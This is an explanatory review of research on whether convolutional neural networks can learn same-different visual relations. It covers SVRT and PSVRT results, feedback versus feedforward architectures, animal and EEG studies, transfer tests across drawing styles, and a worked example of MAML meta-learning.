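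For PSVRT with two items, a short program can judge sameness without working out which pixels belong to which item. It places a shifted copy of the image over the original, multiplies each pixel by the one on top of it and adds up the products. The pixels of an item are 1 or −1 and the background is 0. If two 4×4 items are identical, the shift that lines them up gives a total of 16. If they differ in even one pixel, the total is at most 15 − 1 = 14. The program tries every shift of at least five pixels across or down, since smaller ones could place an item over part of itself, and answers "same" if any total reaches 16. The boosting method that solved problem 1 with Fourier measurements probably exploited the same kind of repetition.

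Some networks can also judge same and different in unfamiliar drawings from whole images, according to *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* and *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*. This suggests that the objects don't have to be separated in the input, although the networks might still learn to separate them internally.

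Separating the objects can reduce the number of comparisons even when a task doesn't strictly require it. In problem 21 of the SVRT, a copy still counts as "same" after rotation and resizing, so a program that compares the image with altered copies of itself would have to try different angles and sizes as well as shifts. With 360 angles, ten sizes and the roughly 62,000 shifts possible in a large PSVRT image, it would need more than 220 million comparisons. A program that had already separated the two shapes could line up their centres and try only the 3,600 combinations of angle and size.

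## Whether comparing objects needs feedback

People can compare two shapes in one image without anyone separating the shapes for them. Kim and colleagues think that convolutional networks struggle to do the same partly because they are feedforward: information passes through the layers from image to answer and never returns to an earlier layer. The visual cortex also has many feedback connections, which run from later areas back to earlier ones. Kim and colleagues argue that brains separate objects through attention, grouping and working memory, which presumably rely on feedback, and that abstract visual reasoning requires such mechanisms.

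### From brains to networks

In the article from Brown University, Thomas Serre, the senior author, described how this might work. A person presumably attends to one object and builds a description of it in working memory, then shifts attention to the other and does the same. The visual system can then compare the two descriptions. Serre added that it isn't clear exactly what the feedback connections do, so their role in this process is a hypothesis.

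According to a 2018 paper by Ricci and colleagues, a single forward pass through the visual cortex seems to be enough to recognise what kind of object is present. But experiments suggest that this pass registers locations too coarsely, so finding an object in clutter takes attention. They find it hard to imagine how anyone could recognise a relation between two objects without knowing where they are, and infer that relations take attention too. They argue that a feedforward network has to store a template for every arrangement in advance, while a brain that shifts its attention can build a description of a relation when it needs one.

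Much of the evidence for this argument concerns spatial relations rather than sameness. Ricci and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that people need attention to judge how two objects are arranged, yet their own feedforward networks learned a spatial relation almost at once. If people need attention for a task that a network learns easily without it, then their need for attention when judging sameness is weak evidence that a network needs it too.

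The Siamese network is also awkward evidence that comparing objects needs feedback, because it has no feedback either. Splitting the objects into separate images by hand imitates the result of attention and grouping, so the experiment can't show that producing this result takes feedback.

### Bees and ducklings

Kim and colleagues contrast their networks with animals that judge sameness after very little training. In a later review, Ricci and colleagues treat bees and ducklings as the standard that artificial systems should meet.

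*Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) reviews the work on bees, which have fewer than a million neurons. In the first experiment, published in 2001, each bee flew into a Y-shaped maze past a sample at the entrance, such as a blue disc. It then chose between two arms, one marked with the same colour as the sample and the other with a different colour, and found sugar water only if it chose the match. The matching arm changed at random from visit to visit. One group of bees trained for 60 trials with blue and yellow, and another with vertical and horizontal stripes. When the experimenters gave each group the other group's stimuli, both groups chose the one that matched the sample. Bees also transferred the rule between odours and colours, and others learned to choose the stimulus that differed from the sample.

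Some critics attributed the result to flower constancy, the tendency of a foraging bee to stay with one kind of flower. Giurfa replies that flower constancy depends on finding food at a particular flower, whereas the sample in the maze never carried a reward. Flower constancy also can't explain why bees learned to choose the stimulus that differed from the sample. This answers that criticism well, but others remain. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* raises the question of whether the bees' success requires a concept of matching or whether associative learning could produce it. The bees were also experienced foragers, and the experimenters could not control what the bees had learned before.

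More important for the binding explanation, the bees never had to separate the items. The sample was alone at the entrance, and the two options were on different arms. The experimenters had already separated them, much as Kim and colleagues did for the Siamese network. The bees did need memory, because they had to choose after leaving the sample behind. (Other researchers lengthened the path between the sample and the choice and found that the memory lasts about five seconds.) An SVRT image involves no such delay, because both curves are present the whole time.

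In a later experiment, bees chose among three coloured discs shown together, two alike and one odd. Some learned to choose the odd disc and others to choose one of the matching pair, and both groups applied what they had learned to new colours. This task is closer to the SVRT, but the discs were still plain, separate objects. Giurfa adds that the bees might have relied on number, choosing the colour that appeared once or the colour that appeared twice.

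Showing items one after another also allows a very simple comparison. If neurons respond less strongly to something they have just responded to, a weak response to the second item indicates a match, whatever the item is. This method doesn't require describing either item as an object, and it would not work on two shapes shown at the same time.

*Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* (2018) models how bees might judge sameness, an ability that scientists usually attribute to the mammalian neocortex or similar regions in birds, and to top-down control over simpler kinds of learning. The model simulates the mushroom bodies, structures in the insect brain that combine information from different senses. According to Giurfa, it reproduces the results of the 2001 experiment for both sameness and difference. The model isn't purely feedforward, because it includes neurons that send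 inhibitory signals back to the mushroom bodies. But this feedback is much simpler than shifting attention between objects, and the objects in the model's task are already separated.

Ducklings are more relevant to whether experience is needed. A newly hatched duckling imprints on a moving thing it sees and then follows it. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Martinho and Kacelnik (2016) in which ducklings imprinted on sameness itself after seeing a single pair of matching objects. Practice might explain the ability in adult humans or foraging bees, but it can't in these ducklings. The ducklings also saw both objects together, unlike the bees in the maze. But the objects were solid and moving, and depth and movement, which a line drawing lacks, help to separate an object from its background. Evolution has also shaped a duckling's brain, so it doesn't start from random weights as an untrained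 network does.

### Brain activity during the two tasks

*Differential Involvement of EEG Oscillatory Components in Sameness versus Spatial-Relation Visual Reasoning* (Alamia, Luo and colleagues, 2021) provides more direct evidence about people. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp while participants judged pairs of shapes built from six squares. Each pair appeared for 30 milliseconds on opposite sides of the screen, and a signal to answer followed about a second later. Participants judged whether the shapes were the same in half the blocks, and whether their arrangement was closer to horizontal or to vertical in the other half.

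A harder task might produce more brain activity regardless of its content, so in the main experiment, with 14 participants, a program adjusted the images to keep accuracy near 80 per cent on both tasks. It moved the shapes further from the centre of the screen to make sameness harder to judge, and brought the pair closer to the diagonal to make the arrangement harder to judge. From about 250 milliseconds after the shapes appeared, the same-different task produced larger responses over the central and rear parts of the scalp than the arrangement task did. It also produced stronger oscillations at 16 to 24 cycles per second, the low beta band.

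A pilot experiment with 14 other people, which didn't adjust the difficulty of the tasks, found a similar difference in beta activity. Those participants were more accurate at judging sameness than arrangement, so the extra activity can't simply reflect a harder task. The size of the difference is less certain, at 1.82 standard deviations in the pilot but only 0.69 in the main experiment. Both figures are probably too high, because Alamia and colleagues calculated them from the part of the data where they had already found a significant difference.

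Alamia and colleagues suggest that the extra activity reflects attention and working memory, since other studies link beta oscillations to both. They call this speculation and say they weren't trying to identify the precise computations. They also note that people might judge the arrangement by treating the two shapes as a single group, which would take up one place in working memory instead of two. The display probably adds to the memory load, because the shapes disappear after 30 milliseconds, before participants have finished comparing them. The extra activity might therefore have more to do with remembering two detailed shapes than with separating them, and it doesn't measure feedback directly.

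The same paper reports a simulation that seems to support the binding explanation. A network with six convolutional layers, trained on 1,000 images made from 30 shapes, learned to judge sameness for those shapes but was at chance on five new ones. A Siamese version also worked on the new shapes. However, it passed the difference between the two objects' features to its final layers, so it was given a ready-made subtraction as well as separated objects, and the simulation can't show which helped. A training set of 1,000 images is also very small for this task, even for networks that can learn it.

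### Feedforward networks that learn the SVRT

The most direct test of the feedback argument is whether a network without feedback can learn the same-different task. Funke and colleagues tried this with ResNet-50, a much deeper convolutional network than those of Kim and colleagues. It had already learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They replaced its final layer with a single output and, for each SVRT problem separately, trained all its weights on 28,000 images. The network scored above 90 per cent on new images in all 23 problems, including those about sameness. Kim and colleagues had used a million training images per problem and reached only 62 per cent on problem 1.

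Funke and colleagues also trained the network on smaller sets of 1,000 and 100 images, repeating them more often to keep the number of presentations at 280,000. As the sets shrank, accuracy fell faster on the same-different problems than on the spatial ones. When they used all 28,000 images but started from random weights, accuracy dropped only slightly on all but one of the spatial problems, and more on the same-different problems. Sameness was therefore harder to learn than spatial relations, even for a network that could learn both, and what the network had learned from photographs seems to have helped.

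Messina, Amato and colleagues (2021), in *Solving the same-different task with convolutional neural networks*, showed that training on photographs isn't essential if there are enough drawings. They started every network from random weights and used 400,000 training images for each of four problems. Three were problems 1, 20 and 21, described earlier, in which the copy is moved, mirrored, or rotated and resized. The fourth, problem 5, asks whether four shapes form two identical pairs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new images for some of the networks. For AlexNet and VGG-19, it shows results from the best settings the team tried.

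| Network | Problem 1 | Problem 5 | Problem 20 | Problem 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| AlexNet, rescaled pixel values | 80.1 | 50.0 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| VGG-19 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 93.8 | 93.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 99.2 | 99.9 | 95.5 | 96.2 |
| ResNet-18 without skip connections | 98.9 | 99.5 | 95.7 | 96.7 |
| DenseNet-201 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 94.3 | 97.5 |
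| CorNet-S | 96.9 | 96.8 | 95.0 | 96.9 |
| CorNet-S without recurrence | 94.2 | 91.0 | 91.5 | 88.3 |

All of these networks are feedforward except CorNet-S, which Messina and colleagues included because its design imitates four areas of the visual cortex. CorNet-S has recurrent connections, which feed the output of part of the network back into that part for further processing. ResNet-18, which has no recurrence, did at least as well as CorNet-S on three of the four problems and nearly as well on the fourth. It reached 90 per cent accuracy on problem 1 within 200,000 images, but took about 35 times as long on problem 21.

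The older networks failed for reasons that seem to have little to do with feedback. *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* attributes the success of ResNets largely to their depth. But VGG-19 stayed at chance with 19 layers, while ResNet-18 succeeded with 18. Skip connections, a distinctive feature of ResNets, carry signals past some of the layers, but removing them made almost no difference to ResNet-18. Batch normalisation, which steadies the signals inside a network, raised VGG-19's accuracy on problem 1 from 50 to 93.8 per cent, but only when the researchers enlarged the images. Rescaling the pixel values alone raised AlexNet's accuracy to 80.1 per cent. Neither change adds feedback or a mechanism for binding.

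This makes the early failures much harder to interpret. A network that stays at chance may lack an ability the task requires, or the scale of its signals may keep training from getting started. Kim and colleagues' PSVRT experiments are less open to this doubt, because the same network learned the spatial task from the same images in every run. Still, a training problem can affect one task more than another, as it did when VGG-19 with batch normalisation learned only two of the four problems.

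### Helpful or necessary?

Before reporting their own results, Funke and colleagues dispute that the early failures show a need for feedback. Sameness might be harder to learn than position for people too. Adults have had a lifetime of practice with both, so testing them can't reveal how hard each was to learn. The best evidence against this argument comes from the ducklings, which had no such practice. But one feat of learning in a newborn animal doesn't show which relation would be harder for people to learn from scratch.

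Even if sameness is harder only for networks, feedback need not be the reason. Brains and networks also differ in how they learn, what they have already learned and how many units they have. The results for VGG-19 and AlexNet support Funke and colleagues' point that small changes in design or training can matter a great deal.

Their most important objection is that a mechanism can be enough for a task without being necessary for it, so the Siamese network's success doesn't show that feedback is needed. Funke and colleagues demonstrate the same mistake with a different task, deciding whether an image contains a closed outline among scattered pieces of line. People are thought to solve this by following the outline. ResNet-50 scored 99.95 per cent, but that doesn't show that it did the same, because a network whose units never respond to more than a 33-pixel window scored close to 90 per cent.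 That network apparently relied on a local clue, the loose end of a short line.

There is also no sharp line between feedback and its absence. If a recurrent network runs for a fixed number of steps, a feedforward network can perform the same calculation. Suppose that a layer receives an input $x$ together with its own previous output. With weights $W$ for the input and $U$ for the feedback, three steps are

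$$h_1=f(Wx),\qquad h_2=f(Wx+Uh_1),\qquad h_3=f(Wx+Uh_2)$$

where $f$ sets negative values to zero. A feedforward network with three layers, each of which also receives $x$, gives exactly the same result if its layers use the same weights. Feedback therefore doesn't make any otherwise impossible calculation possible in a fixed number of steps. Its advantage is that the network can use one set of weights repeatedly instead of learning a separate set for every layer.

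Messina and colleagues came close to testing this advantage with a version of CorNet-S without recurrence. They unrolled the network into a longer feedforward one and let each copy of a layer learn its own weights. Accuracy fell by about three percentage points on problem 1 and almost nine on problem 21. They suggest that sharing weights between steps makes training more stable. So recurrence helped this network, but it can't be necessary, because the ResNets succeeded without it. CorNet-S also doesn't fully test Serre's proposal, because each of its recurrent connections stays within one of its four blocks, whereas Serre describes signals that return from higher visual areas to lower ones.

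The part of the argument about grouping is also in doubt. Many researchers assumed that people need feedback, or sideways connections between neighbouring neurons, to join separate pieces of line into a contour, because there seemed to be too many possible contours for a feedforward system to handle. Kim and colleagues raise the same worry about arrangements of objects. *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2025) tested the assumption about contours with AlexNet. Each image contained 256 small striped patches. In half the images, 12 of the patches lined up along a path, and in the other half the patches in those places pointed in random directions.

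Doshi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the responses of each AlexNet layer to determine whether the image contained a path. When AlexNet's weights were random, accuracy was no higher than 60 per cent for any layer. Accuracy for the best layer was 68 per cent after AlexNet had learned to classify photographs, and 94.3 per cent after further training on the contour task itself. The network seems to have used the alignment of the patches, since its accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers shifted them sideways by up to eight pixels. This shift broke the smooth path but left neighbouring patches close together and pointing in similar directions.

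This shows that a feedforward network can learn at least one kind of grouping, but only after training aimed at it. Detecting a contour is also easier than binding two objects, because the network doesn't have to keep one contour apart from another or make each available for comparison. Doshi and colleagues suggest that feedback and sideways connections may refine the signals that a feedforward process then combines, and they don't conclude that brains manage without feedback.

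### What the successes leave open

The results refute the claim that judging sameness requires feedback, at least for SVRT images, and the claim that ordinary convolutional networks can't learn the task. They don't rule out the weaker claim that feedback makes learning easier or more efficient, which has some support from CorNet-S. Even in 2018, Kim and colleagues sometimes put their point in this weaker form, saying that feedback "may" be the key to abstract visual reasoning. Ricci and colleagues later wrote that they weren't committed to any particular way of implementing same-different judgements in neural networks.

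The binding explanation doesn't depend on the premise that comparing objects needs feedback. ResNets might have learned to separate the two curves using feedforward layers alone, in which case the early networks may have failed because they never learned to do so. Or the ResNets might judge sameness without separating the curves. High accuracy is consistent with both possibilities, and neither Funke and colleagues nor Messina and colleagues examined the networks' internal responses to determine which is correct. Both groups also used only SVRT images, so they didn't test whether deeper networks avoid the straining effect that Kim and colleagues found in larger PSVRT images.

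Both groups measured accuracy mainly on new images from the program that made the training images. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* similarly found that ResNets pretrained to classify photographs could compare new objects of the kind used in their same-different training. But accuracy can be much lower on unfamiliar styles of drawing, as *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* notes in its summary of earlier work.

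Messina and colleagues tested whether networks trained on one problem could solve another without further training. The networks that had learned problem 1 scored only 51 to 53 per cent on problem 21, so they could match shapes that had moved but not shapes that had also turned or changed size. Recurrent connections again helped but weren't necessary. After training on problem 1, CorNet-S scored 73.6 per cent on problem 5 with its recurrent connections and 63.9 per cent without them, but the feedforward ResNet-34 scored 84.4 per cent.

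More surprisingly, DenseNet-201 scored 97.4 per cent on problem 20 after training on problem 21, although it had never trained on mirrored copies. Messina and colleagues call this kind of result remarkable, but it may also mean that the network hadn't learned the exact rule of problem 21. Rotating and resizing an irregular shape doesn't turn it into its mirror image, so a network that applied the rule strictly would have answered "different". Because "different" shapes in the SVRT rarely resemble each other, the network hardly ever had to reject a mirror image in training, and it may have learned to accept any two shapes that are roughly alike.

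## Whether networks that pass the test have learned the relation

Testing a network on more images from the SVRT program would not reveal whether it had learned to accept any two roughly similar shapes. Stabinger and colleagues suspect that ResNet's high scores on the SVRT are due more to flaws like this in the test images than to any skill at comparison, because ResNet did poorly on their own, more tightly controlled same-different task.

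*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* shows that a network can succeed with a narrow rule. A ResNet-50 learned to judge whether two squares of random noise were identical. It was right 94.9 per cent of the time on new noise squares, but only 50 per cent on curves like those of problem 1 and on handwritten characters. It probably compared only a small patch of each square, such as two pixels in one corner. If two noise squares match there, they almost certainly match everywhere, but most line drawings have nothing in their corners to compare.

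### The rule of problem 1 in nine new styles

In their 2022 article in the *Journal of Vision*, Puebla and Bowers kept the rule of problem 1 and changed only the drawings. Six of their nine new styles use polygons, which are irregular, regular, open (with one side missing), drawn with a line two pixels wide instead of one, drawn in a random colour, or filled with black. In these styles, as in problem 1, "different" shapes usually look quite unlike each other.

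In the other three styles (scrambled, lines and arrows), the second shape of a "different" pair is an altered version of the first.

Puebla and Bowers's main network was a ResNet-50 already trained to classify photographs. They trained it further on 28,000 images of problem 1 and tested it on 5,600 images in each style, including the original. They trained ten copies of each network they studied and averaged the results to reduce the effect of chance differences between copies.

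They measured AUC rather than accuracy because the best cut-off between "same" and "different" may vary with the style. Suppose a network gives every identical pair of arrows a 90 per cent probability of being the same and every other pair 80 per cent. With the usual cut-off of 50 per cent, it labels everything "same" and has an accuracy of 50 per cent, but its AUC is a perfect 1.0. This happens to some extent in practice. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, a ResNet-50 trained to compare photographs of objects had an accuracy of 50.1 per cent on curves but an AUC of 0.83. AUC is therefore a lenient measure, and a badly placed cut-off can't explain a poor AUC.

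In the first simulation, ResNet-50 scored above 0.9 on new images of problem 1. Its results were outstanding or excellent on irregular, regular and open polygons, acceptable on wider lines and scrambled shapes, and poor on random colours, filled shapes, lines and arrows. Pretraining on hand-drawn sketches instead of photographs made little difference. The overall pattern was also the same for networks from 18 to 152 layers deep, although ResNet-152 did better than ResNet-50 on wider lines and filled shapes.

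### More styles and a second task

The networks may have failed because a single style gave them too little to learn from. The second simulation therefore trained them on problem 1 and eight of the new styles, and tested them on the ninth. In the third, they learned same and different only from problem 1, but they also learned to judge whether the lower object was to the right or left of the upper one, using images in every style. The fourth simulation combined the training on eight new styles with this second task.

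For the fifth, the networks trained on both tasks with all ten styles and were tested on four new ones. One new style was rectangles, which could differ in width or height, and another was straight lines, which could differ in length. Connected squares were the shapes from the lines style with a horizontal stroke added. Connected circles were a large and a small circle, one above the other, and in a "different" pair their order was reversed from one shape to the other.

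The table lists the styles on which the average AUC was poor, meaning 0.7 or less.

| Same-different training | Position training | ResNet-50 | Relation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | None | Random colour, filled, lines, arrows | Random colour, lines, arrows |
| Problem 1 and eight new styles | None | Lines | Lines |
| Problem 1 | All ten styles | Lines, arrows | Arrows |
| Problem 1 and eight new styles | All ten styles | Lines | Lines |
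| Problem 1 and nine new styles | The same ten styles | Straight lines, connected squares, connected circles | Straight lines, connected squares, connected circles |

The extra training helped, but unevenly. Performance on arrows was barely acceptable in the second simulation, and adding position training in the fourth did not make the networks reliable on lines. Puebla and Bowers also tried a different second task, naming the style of each image, which helped less than judging position did.

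The relation network compares every pair of locations in a feature map, so it should have an advantage if comparison is what ordinary networks lack. It did better than ResNet-50 in the first two simulations but had much the same trouble in the last two. A version with an 8×8 grid of locations outperformed one with a 4×4 grid, often by a wide margin. This fits the earlier suggestion that a coarse grid was partly why relation networks failed on PSVRT. But even with the finer grid, the network did not learn a rule that worked in every style.

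In the fifth simulation, both networks judged position almost perfectly in all four new styles, but their AUC for sameness was acceptable only on rectangles. Puebla and Bowers examined the best copy of each network and found that most errors came from giving "different" pairs a high probability of being the same. On rectangles, the probabilities for "different" pairs were more evenly spread.

The most revealing case involves connected squares. Networks trained on the lines style could tell same from different in that style, but not when each shape had one extra horizontal stroke. The rule had not changed, and in both styles the "different" shapes are mirror images. Puebla and Bowers conclude that current deep convolutional networks cannot learn same-different relations.

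The result is less surprising because the lines style does not require a network to compare shapes. It contains only one shape and its mirror image, in various sizes, so a network could learn a detector for each form and answer "different" whenever both respond. The scrambled style has a similar weakness. A "same" image contains two intact polygons, while in a "different" image one is in pieces, so a network could answer by detecting a broken outline. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, a network with two convolutional layers was trained in the ordinary way on all ten styles. It reached 99 per cent accuracy on new scrambled images and 80 per cent on new lines images, though such networks were generally at chance on the other styles.

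The ten styles therefore do less than their number suggests to make a network learn a general rule. The networks' failure on connected squares is good evidence that they had not learned such a rule, but weak evidence that no training images could teach them one.

More thorough training on problem 1 doesn't close the gap. In *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, Puebla and Bowers allowed a ResNet-50 up to 100 passes through the training images. Its accuracy was 99.0 per cent on new images of problem 1, but averaged 68.9 per cent on the 13 other styles. Among those 13, it exceeded 90 per cent only on irregular and open polygons.

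### Twenty shapes in ten sizes

In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 82 to 58 per cent on new shapes in the familiar style. The training images used only 20 rounded shapes, which make 20 identical pairs and 190 different ones. With 16,000 training images, each identical pair appeared about 400 times, so a network could learn the answer for each pair separately. The test with new shapes had only 60 images, and guessing could easily produce the roughly 35 right answers that AlexNet gave. On rectangles, AlexNet answered "same" every time.

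ResNet-50 hardly learned the task. Its accuracy on new images of the training shapes was 49.7 per cent after ten passes through the data and 56.0 per cent after 70. This seems to contradict the reports of ResNets scoring above 90 per cent on the SVRT.

The study suggests that AlexNet may have benefited from fully connected layers between its convolutional layers and its output, which ResNet-50 lacks. These layers could help relate distant parts of an image. But they can't be essential, because Funke and colleagues' ResNet-50 also lacked them and solved every SVRT problem.

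The images suggest that differences in size are a better explanation. Each shape had one of ten sizes, chosen independently, so nine out of ten "same" pairs differed in size. In problem 1, identical curves always have the same size, so a network can match them point by point. A ResNet also took far longer to learn problem 21, which allows rotation as well as resizing, than problem 1.

Too little training is a less likely cause. Seventy passes make more than a million image presentations, about four times as many as Funke and colleagues used for each problem. The training procedure also worked on another task, where ResNet-50 scored 99.8 per cent at judging whether a dot lay inside a closed outline. But settings that suit one task can be wrong for another, and the study did not separate the effects of size, variety of shapes and training settings. Because ResNet-50 did not learn the same-different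 task, its failure adds little to the evidence about transfer.

Limited variety in the training shapes is a more plausible reason for AlexNet's failure on new ones. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* found that a vision transformer needed at least 1,024 different curves, in at least 25,600 images, to do well on unfamiliar styles. A convolutional network may need a different number, but 20 shapes are very few by comparison.

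### Did people see the same images?

Puebla and Bowers contrast their networks with humans and chimpanzees, who can judge whether things are the same even when those things look quite unlike earlier examples, but their 2022 article reports no test of people on the new images. People would probably find most of the styles easy, but some pairs may be hard. The rectangles, for example, have sides of 16 to 64 pixels and can differ by as little as 4 pixels, or about 6 per cent of the longest side. Someone glancing at two such rectangles in different places might well call them the same. Without human scores, it is hard to know how much of a network's shortfall on rectangles and straight lines comes from lacking the concept of sameness and how much comes from the difficulty of measuring small differences.

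*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* directly compares people with networks. Six students saw images from the sets used for AlexNet, each for half a second. Nobody told them the rule, but they learned after each answer whether it was right. They were well above chance in the first 50 trials and reached about 90 per cent correct in the next 100. Without further feedback, they did about as well on new shapes and on rectangles.

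Six people are too few to rule out a modest decline, but their results clearly differ from AlexNet's and show that the images are not especially hard for human vision. But like the participants in the SVRT study, the students already knew what sameness is and only had to discover that it was the rule.

Funke and colleagues also tested people on the closed-outline task that ResNet-50 had solved almost perfectly, and people scored 88.39 per cent. The network also did well on several of 15 variations of the task, including outlines with more sides and images without the distracting open lines. But it performed almost at chance when the lines changed in width or colour, while people still scored 90.52 per cent when the lines were white instead of black.

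Outscoring people on familiar images therefore did not show how well the network would do on images drawn with a different pen. Because this task involves no comparison between two objects, the result also suggests that some of the failures in Puebla and Bowers' simulations are not specific to judging sameness.

### What counts as the same?

Puebla told Quanta Magazine that someone who grasps a relation can apply it to "whatever comes to you", and that convolutional networks should meet the same standard. This standard is reasonable for an abstract concept, because a rule that works only for thin black curves is not what people mean by "same", however accurate it is on those curves.

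But transfer to a new style also depends on what the training images show about the rule. Images of problem 1 give little indication that a mirror image counts as different. A network that learned "the same apart from reflection" would be just as accurate in training but would classify every image in the lines style as "same".

At least one network seems to have learned something like this. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* tested a vision transformer trained first to match images with captions and then on curves. It was nearly perfect on most of the nine styles, but answered "same" to every image of lines. In new tests where each "different" pair was an object and its mirror image, its accuracy fell from 99.6 to 77.1 per cent on curves and from 97.7 to 51.6 per cent on handwritten characters. The researchers suggest that the transformer may have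 learned to ignore reflection because its earlier training included flipped copies of images.

They also think the transformer accepts any two objects whose internal descriptions are similar enough. It answered "same" almost every time on rectangles, straight lines, connected squares and connected circles. In all four styles, its descriptions of different objects were more alike than its descriptions of different curves had been, so a cut-off that worked for curves was too lenient. In three of them, it still gave identical pairs somewhat higher scores than different ones, so it had not lost the distinction altogether.

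Puebla and Bowers are unconvinced. In *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, they found that a transformer of this kind did not do well on seven of their 13 styles, and they argue that networks need much more severe tests before anyone credits them with human-like abilities. The two groups largely agree about which styles cause trouble, but disagree about whether a tolerance for mirror images and near-copies means that a network has not learned the relation or has learned a looser version of it.

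The second reading is plausible for the transformer. A looser notion of sameness is useful with photographs, where two views of one object never match pixel for pixel. But that reading fits the convolutional networks poorly. The ResNet-50 in the same study did not consistently accept mirror images in the lines style, and its answers there looked random.

Another test from Puebla and Bowers' 2024 study makes a lenient cut-off an unlikely explanation too. In a match-to-sample task, each image contains one shape at the top and two below, and the network must choose which of the lower shapes matches the upper one. It can do this by picking the more similar shape, without any cut-off for how similar two shapes must be to count as the same. ResNet-50 scored 99.2 per cent in the original style but averaged 65.1 per cent on the other 13 styles, no better than in the same-different task.

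### Missing objects or unfamiliar features?

Even if the convolutional networks have not learned the relation, a lack of binding may not be the reason. They might fail on a new style because they can't separate its objects, or because their filters describe the objects badly. The third simulation helps to distinguish these causes. ResNet-50 did poorly on random colours and filled shapes after training on problem 1 alone, but not after it had also learned to judge position in images of those styles, even though it still learned same and different only from problem 1.

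So the problem with these two styles was probably, at least partly, that their features were unfamiliar to the network. Training on position favoured filters that respond to coloured lines and solid shapes, and the network's existing way of judging sameness then worked better. The network also trained for a few more passes, which may have helped a little. The sensitivity to line width and colour in the closed-outline task supports the same interpretation.

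Here, as in PSVRT, a network can judge position without separating the objects. If the lower object is to the right of the upper one, black pixels near the bottom of the image tend to be further right than those near the top. The networks' success at judging position in new styles therefore doesn't show that they located both objects and failed only to compare them. It does show that their filters responded to the new drawings, so their failures on sameness weren't due to a complete inability to process the drawings.

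Lines and scrambled shapes seem to pose a different problem, since the Siamese networks trained on irregular polygons did badly on both. Connected squares best support the binding explanation, because separating the objects helped a great deal there. Arrows are harder to assign to either problem. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* notes that the arrows sometimes overlap or lie closer together than any of its training curves did, which would make them hard to separate. But an arrowhead's direction is also a small detail that a network could easily lose.

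Poor transfer therefore has several causes, and averaging over many styles hides them. A more informative experiment would test one new style at a time and vary the distance between the objects without changing their shapes. If a network failed only when the objects were close together, it would probably be having trouble separating them. If it failed at every distance but succeeded after learning another task in that style, its features would be a more likely cause.

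Funke told Quanta Magazine that the results from Puebla and Bowers suggest that convolutional networks are not generalising the concept, but she advised great care before claiming that such networks can't learn it. She and her colleagues made a similar point in their study of closed outlines. They argued that it is as hard to prove that a network lacks a concept as to prove that it has one, since two systems can share an ability and still perform differently.

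Santoro said that "absence of evidence is not necessarily evidence of absence", and that researchers must find the conditions under which a network learns a function. Puebla and Bowers tested only some of those conditions, by varying the number of styles and adding a second task. Small convolutional networks have since done well on most of the same styles after meta-learning, which changes the training method but not the architecture or the images. Arrows, lines and scrambled shapes remained the hardest.

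## Whether different training can supply what is missing

If the early failures come from the architecture, as Kim and colleagues argued, changing only the training should help little. Much of the research on visual relations has redesigned the network instead. *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023), for example, tests several networks with new components meant for relational reasoning. Two other studies trained convolutional networks differently, one by changing the learning algorithm and the other by changing what the networks had learned beforehand.

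### Learning a good starting point

Gupta, Rane, McCoy and Griffiths changed the training algorithm in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*. They used model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017. Meta-learning prepares a network to learn well from a small amount of further training.

Ordinary training looks for a single set of weights that does well on every task at once. Let $L_t(\phi)$ be the loss on task $t$, which measures how far a network with weights $\phi$ is from the right answers. Ordinary training minimises the sum of the losses:

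$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conventional}}=\sum_{t} L_t(\phi)$$

MAML looks for starting weights $\theta$ from which a little training on any one task works well, so it minimises the losses after that training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAML}}=\sum_{t} L_t(\phi_t),\qquad \phi_t=\theta-\alpha\nabla L_t(\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla L_t(\theta)$ is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The inner loop calculates $\phi_t$ by training a temporary copy of the network on one task. The outer loop then changes $\theta$ itself so that future copies will do better after their own training. The research group Bayesian and Neural Systems (2018) describes the inner loop as taking one to five steps, and Gupta and colleagues use one.

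A network with a single weight is enough to show an update. Suppose task 1 has the loss $4(\theta-1)^2$ and task 2 has the loss $(\theta-3)^2$, so the ideal weights are 1 and 3. If $\theta$ starts at 2 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the gradients are 8 and −2, and the inner loop gives

$$\phi_1=2-0.1\times 8=1.2,\qquad \phi_2=2-0.1\times(-2)=2.2$$

The losses at these new weights are 0.16 and 0.64, or 0.8 in total, and their slopes are 1.6 and −1.6. A small change in $\theta$ changes $\phi_1$ by 0.2 times as much and $\phi_2$ by 0.8 times as much. The gradient for the outer loop is therefore 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 1.6 = −0.96. With an outer learning rate of 0.1, $\theta$ rises to 2.096, and the total loss after another inner step falls to about 0.72.

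Ordinary training from the same point would move the weight in the opposite direction. Its gradient is 8 − 2 = 6, so the same learning rate takes the weight to 1.4, where the summed loss is lowest. MAML eventually settles at 2.6. This starting weight can be far from the ideal for task 1 because a single step removes most of that error.

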